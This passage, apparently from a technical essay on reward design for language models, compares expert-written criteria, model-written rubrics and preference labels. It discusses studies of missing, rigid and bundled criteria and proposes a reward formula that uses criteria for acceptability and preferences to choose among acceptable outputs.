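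Adding the criteria lowered the model's rate of exact score matches for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The changes ranged from a gain of 2.03 percentage points to a loss of 13.34, with an average loss of about 3. Adding the experts' explanations of example scores did not help either, and seven of the nine results were still worse than with background alone.

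This may reflect the method more than the experts. The model was LLaMA-3.1-8B, and a larger, stronger model might make better use of written criteria. AlphaEdit was designed mainly for changing facts, and putting criteria into a model's parameters is different from having a judge check them one at a time. The experts also stated their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described how they thought they should judge rather than how they actually did. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, although none changed by more than a point. A description written later might fit the later scores better.

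Bansal and colleagues reduce the problem of late collection by starting from judgements of individual examples. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained each grade, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked that the resulting scores ranked queries in the experts' preferred order. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) does not rely on experts to state criteria. It trains a model to write rubrics that distinguish experts' own writing from a language model's, then trains the language model on those rubrics until the difference disappears. This can capture standards that experts cannot put into words, but it may also reward habits of human writing that are unrelated to quality.

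### Missing, rigid and bundled criteria

A rubric can fail even if its author knows exactly what they want. Yue and colleagues examined rubrics that a language model writes for each prompt before a judge compares the answers. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B chose the best answer 50.6% of the time with its own rubrics and 57.0% of the time without them. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did about equally well either way.

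Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify samples of Qwen3-8B's failures. The most common faults were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were misaligned with the request or too rigid (24.1%). They attribute both to the model writing the rubric without seeing the answers, so it could not anticipate what would distinguish them. For the duplicate-removal task, such a rubric might reject B and C because it requires a set, and accept D because it has no criterion for order.

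Their criticism is explicitly about rubrics that a model writes on the spot, not those that experts write for a benchmark. But *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) found signs of the same faults in 1,135 physician-written criteria from HealthBench Professional. Five language models judged, by majority vote, that 55.9% of the criteria were misaligned or rigid and that 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the prompt implied. These rates are uncertain because the models agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty (kappas of 0.08 to 0.30) and no physician checked their judgments.

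Dixit and Hosseini have firmer evidence about criteria that bundle several requirements. They split each criterion of the form "at least one of the following" into separate items that shared its points, then had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, but the ranking of six models did not change.

The paper recommends splitting criteria that bundle several requirements, but partly concedes that a bundled criterion may be exactly right when the requirements are acceptable alternatives. If a program only has to be either fast on long lists or able to handle nested lists, then A, B and C should all get full credit. Splitting the criterion would give each of them half the points and favour a program that did both, even for a user who needed only one.

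### Criteria for acceptability, preferences for the rest

Criteria work best for requirements that experts can state and graders can check, while preferences are more useful for differences that experts notice but cannot easily write down as criteria. A developer can combine them by using criteria to decide which outputs are acceptable and preferences only to choose among those.

The reward formula of Mehta and colleagues is a partial solution. It adds the share of required criteria that an output meets to α times the share of bonus criteria it meets, then subtracts a penalty for certain errors. If α is less than one divided by the number of required criteria, bonus credit cannot make up for a missed requirement. With two requirements and an α below 0.5, D could never score higher than C. In their experiment on instruction following, they treated every criterion as required, so they did not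 test the use of bonus criteria.

Preference labels can take the place of the bonus criteria. Suppose q is the share of requirements met, and u is a Bradley-Terry reward fitted only to comparisons between acceptable outputs. The combined reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta\,u(x,y) & \text{if } q = 1 \\ q(x,y) & \text{if } q < 1 \end{cases}$$

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and the lowest u among acceptable outputs is set to 0. If 60% of experts prefer A to B, then u is 0.41 for A and 0 for B. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal policy is as follows.

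| Program | Requirements met | Combined reward | Share of the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 1.04 | 60% |
| B | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 40% |
| D | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.3% |

The policy keeps the experts' split between A and B and almost never writes D. Adjusting β alone could not achieve both. A developer who did not want preferences to influence the choice between A and B could set u to zero, and the policy would keep its starting mixture of the two.

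This is a calculation about the optimum, not an experimental result. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the small gap between A and B again, so the design needs a version of GRPO without that step. It also needs requirements that catch real faults. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, and a design like this one would treat all of those patches as acceptable.

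The choice between A and C should depend on the user's situation, which a rubric can include as a condition, such as "If the items may be lists, the program must handle them." Yue and colleagues point out that ordinary lists of criteria, which a judge applies one by one to every answer, express such conditions badly. They instead give the judge written instructions on what to consider first and when each rule applies. Instructions developed from 100 examples per subject raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 to 70.5%, but most models did not improve significantly on pairs of HealthBench answers.

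A criterion can also reward an answer that asks what the list contains or offers both programs, which a choice between A and C cannot do. But deciding when a question is worth asking takes judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas compared seven groups of criteria and found that physicians disagreed most often about the criteria on seeking more context, in 30% of cases.
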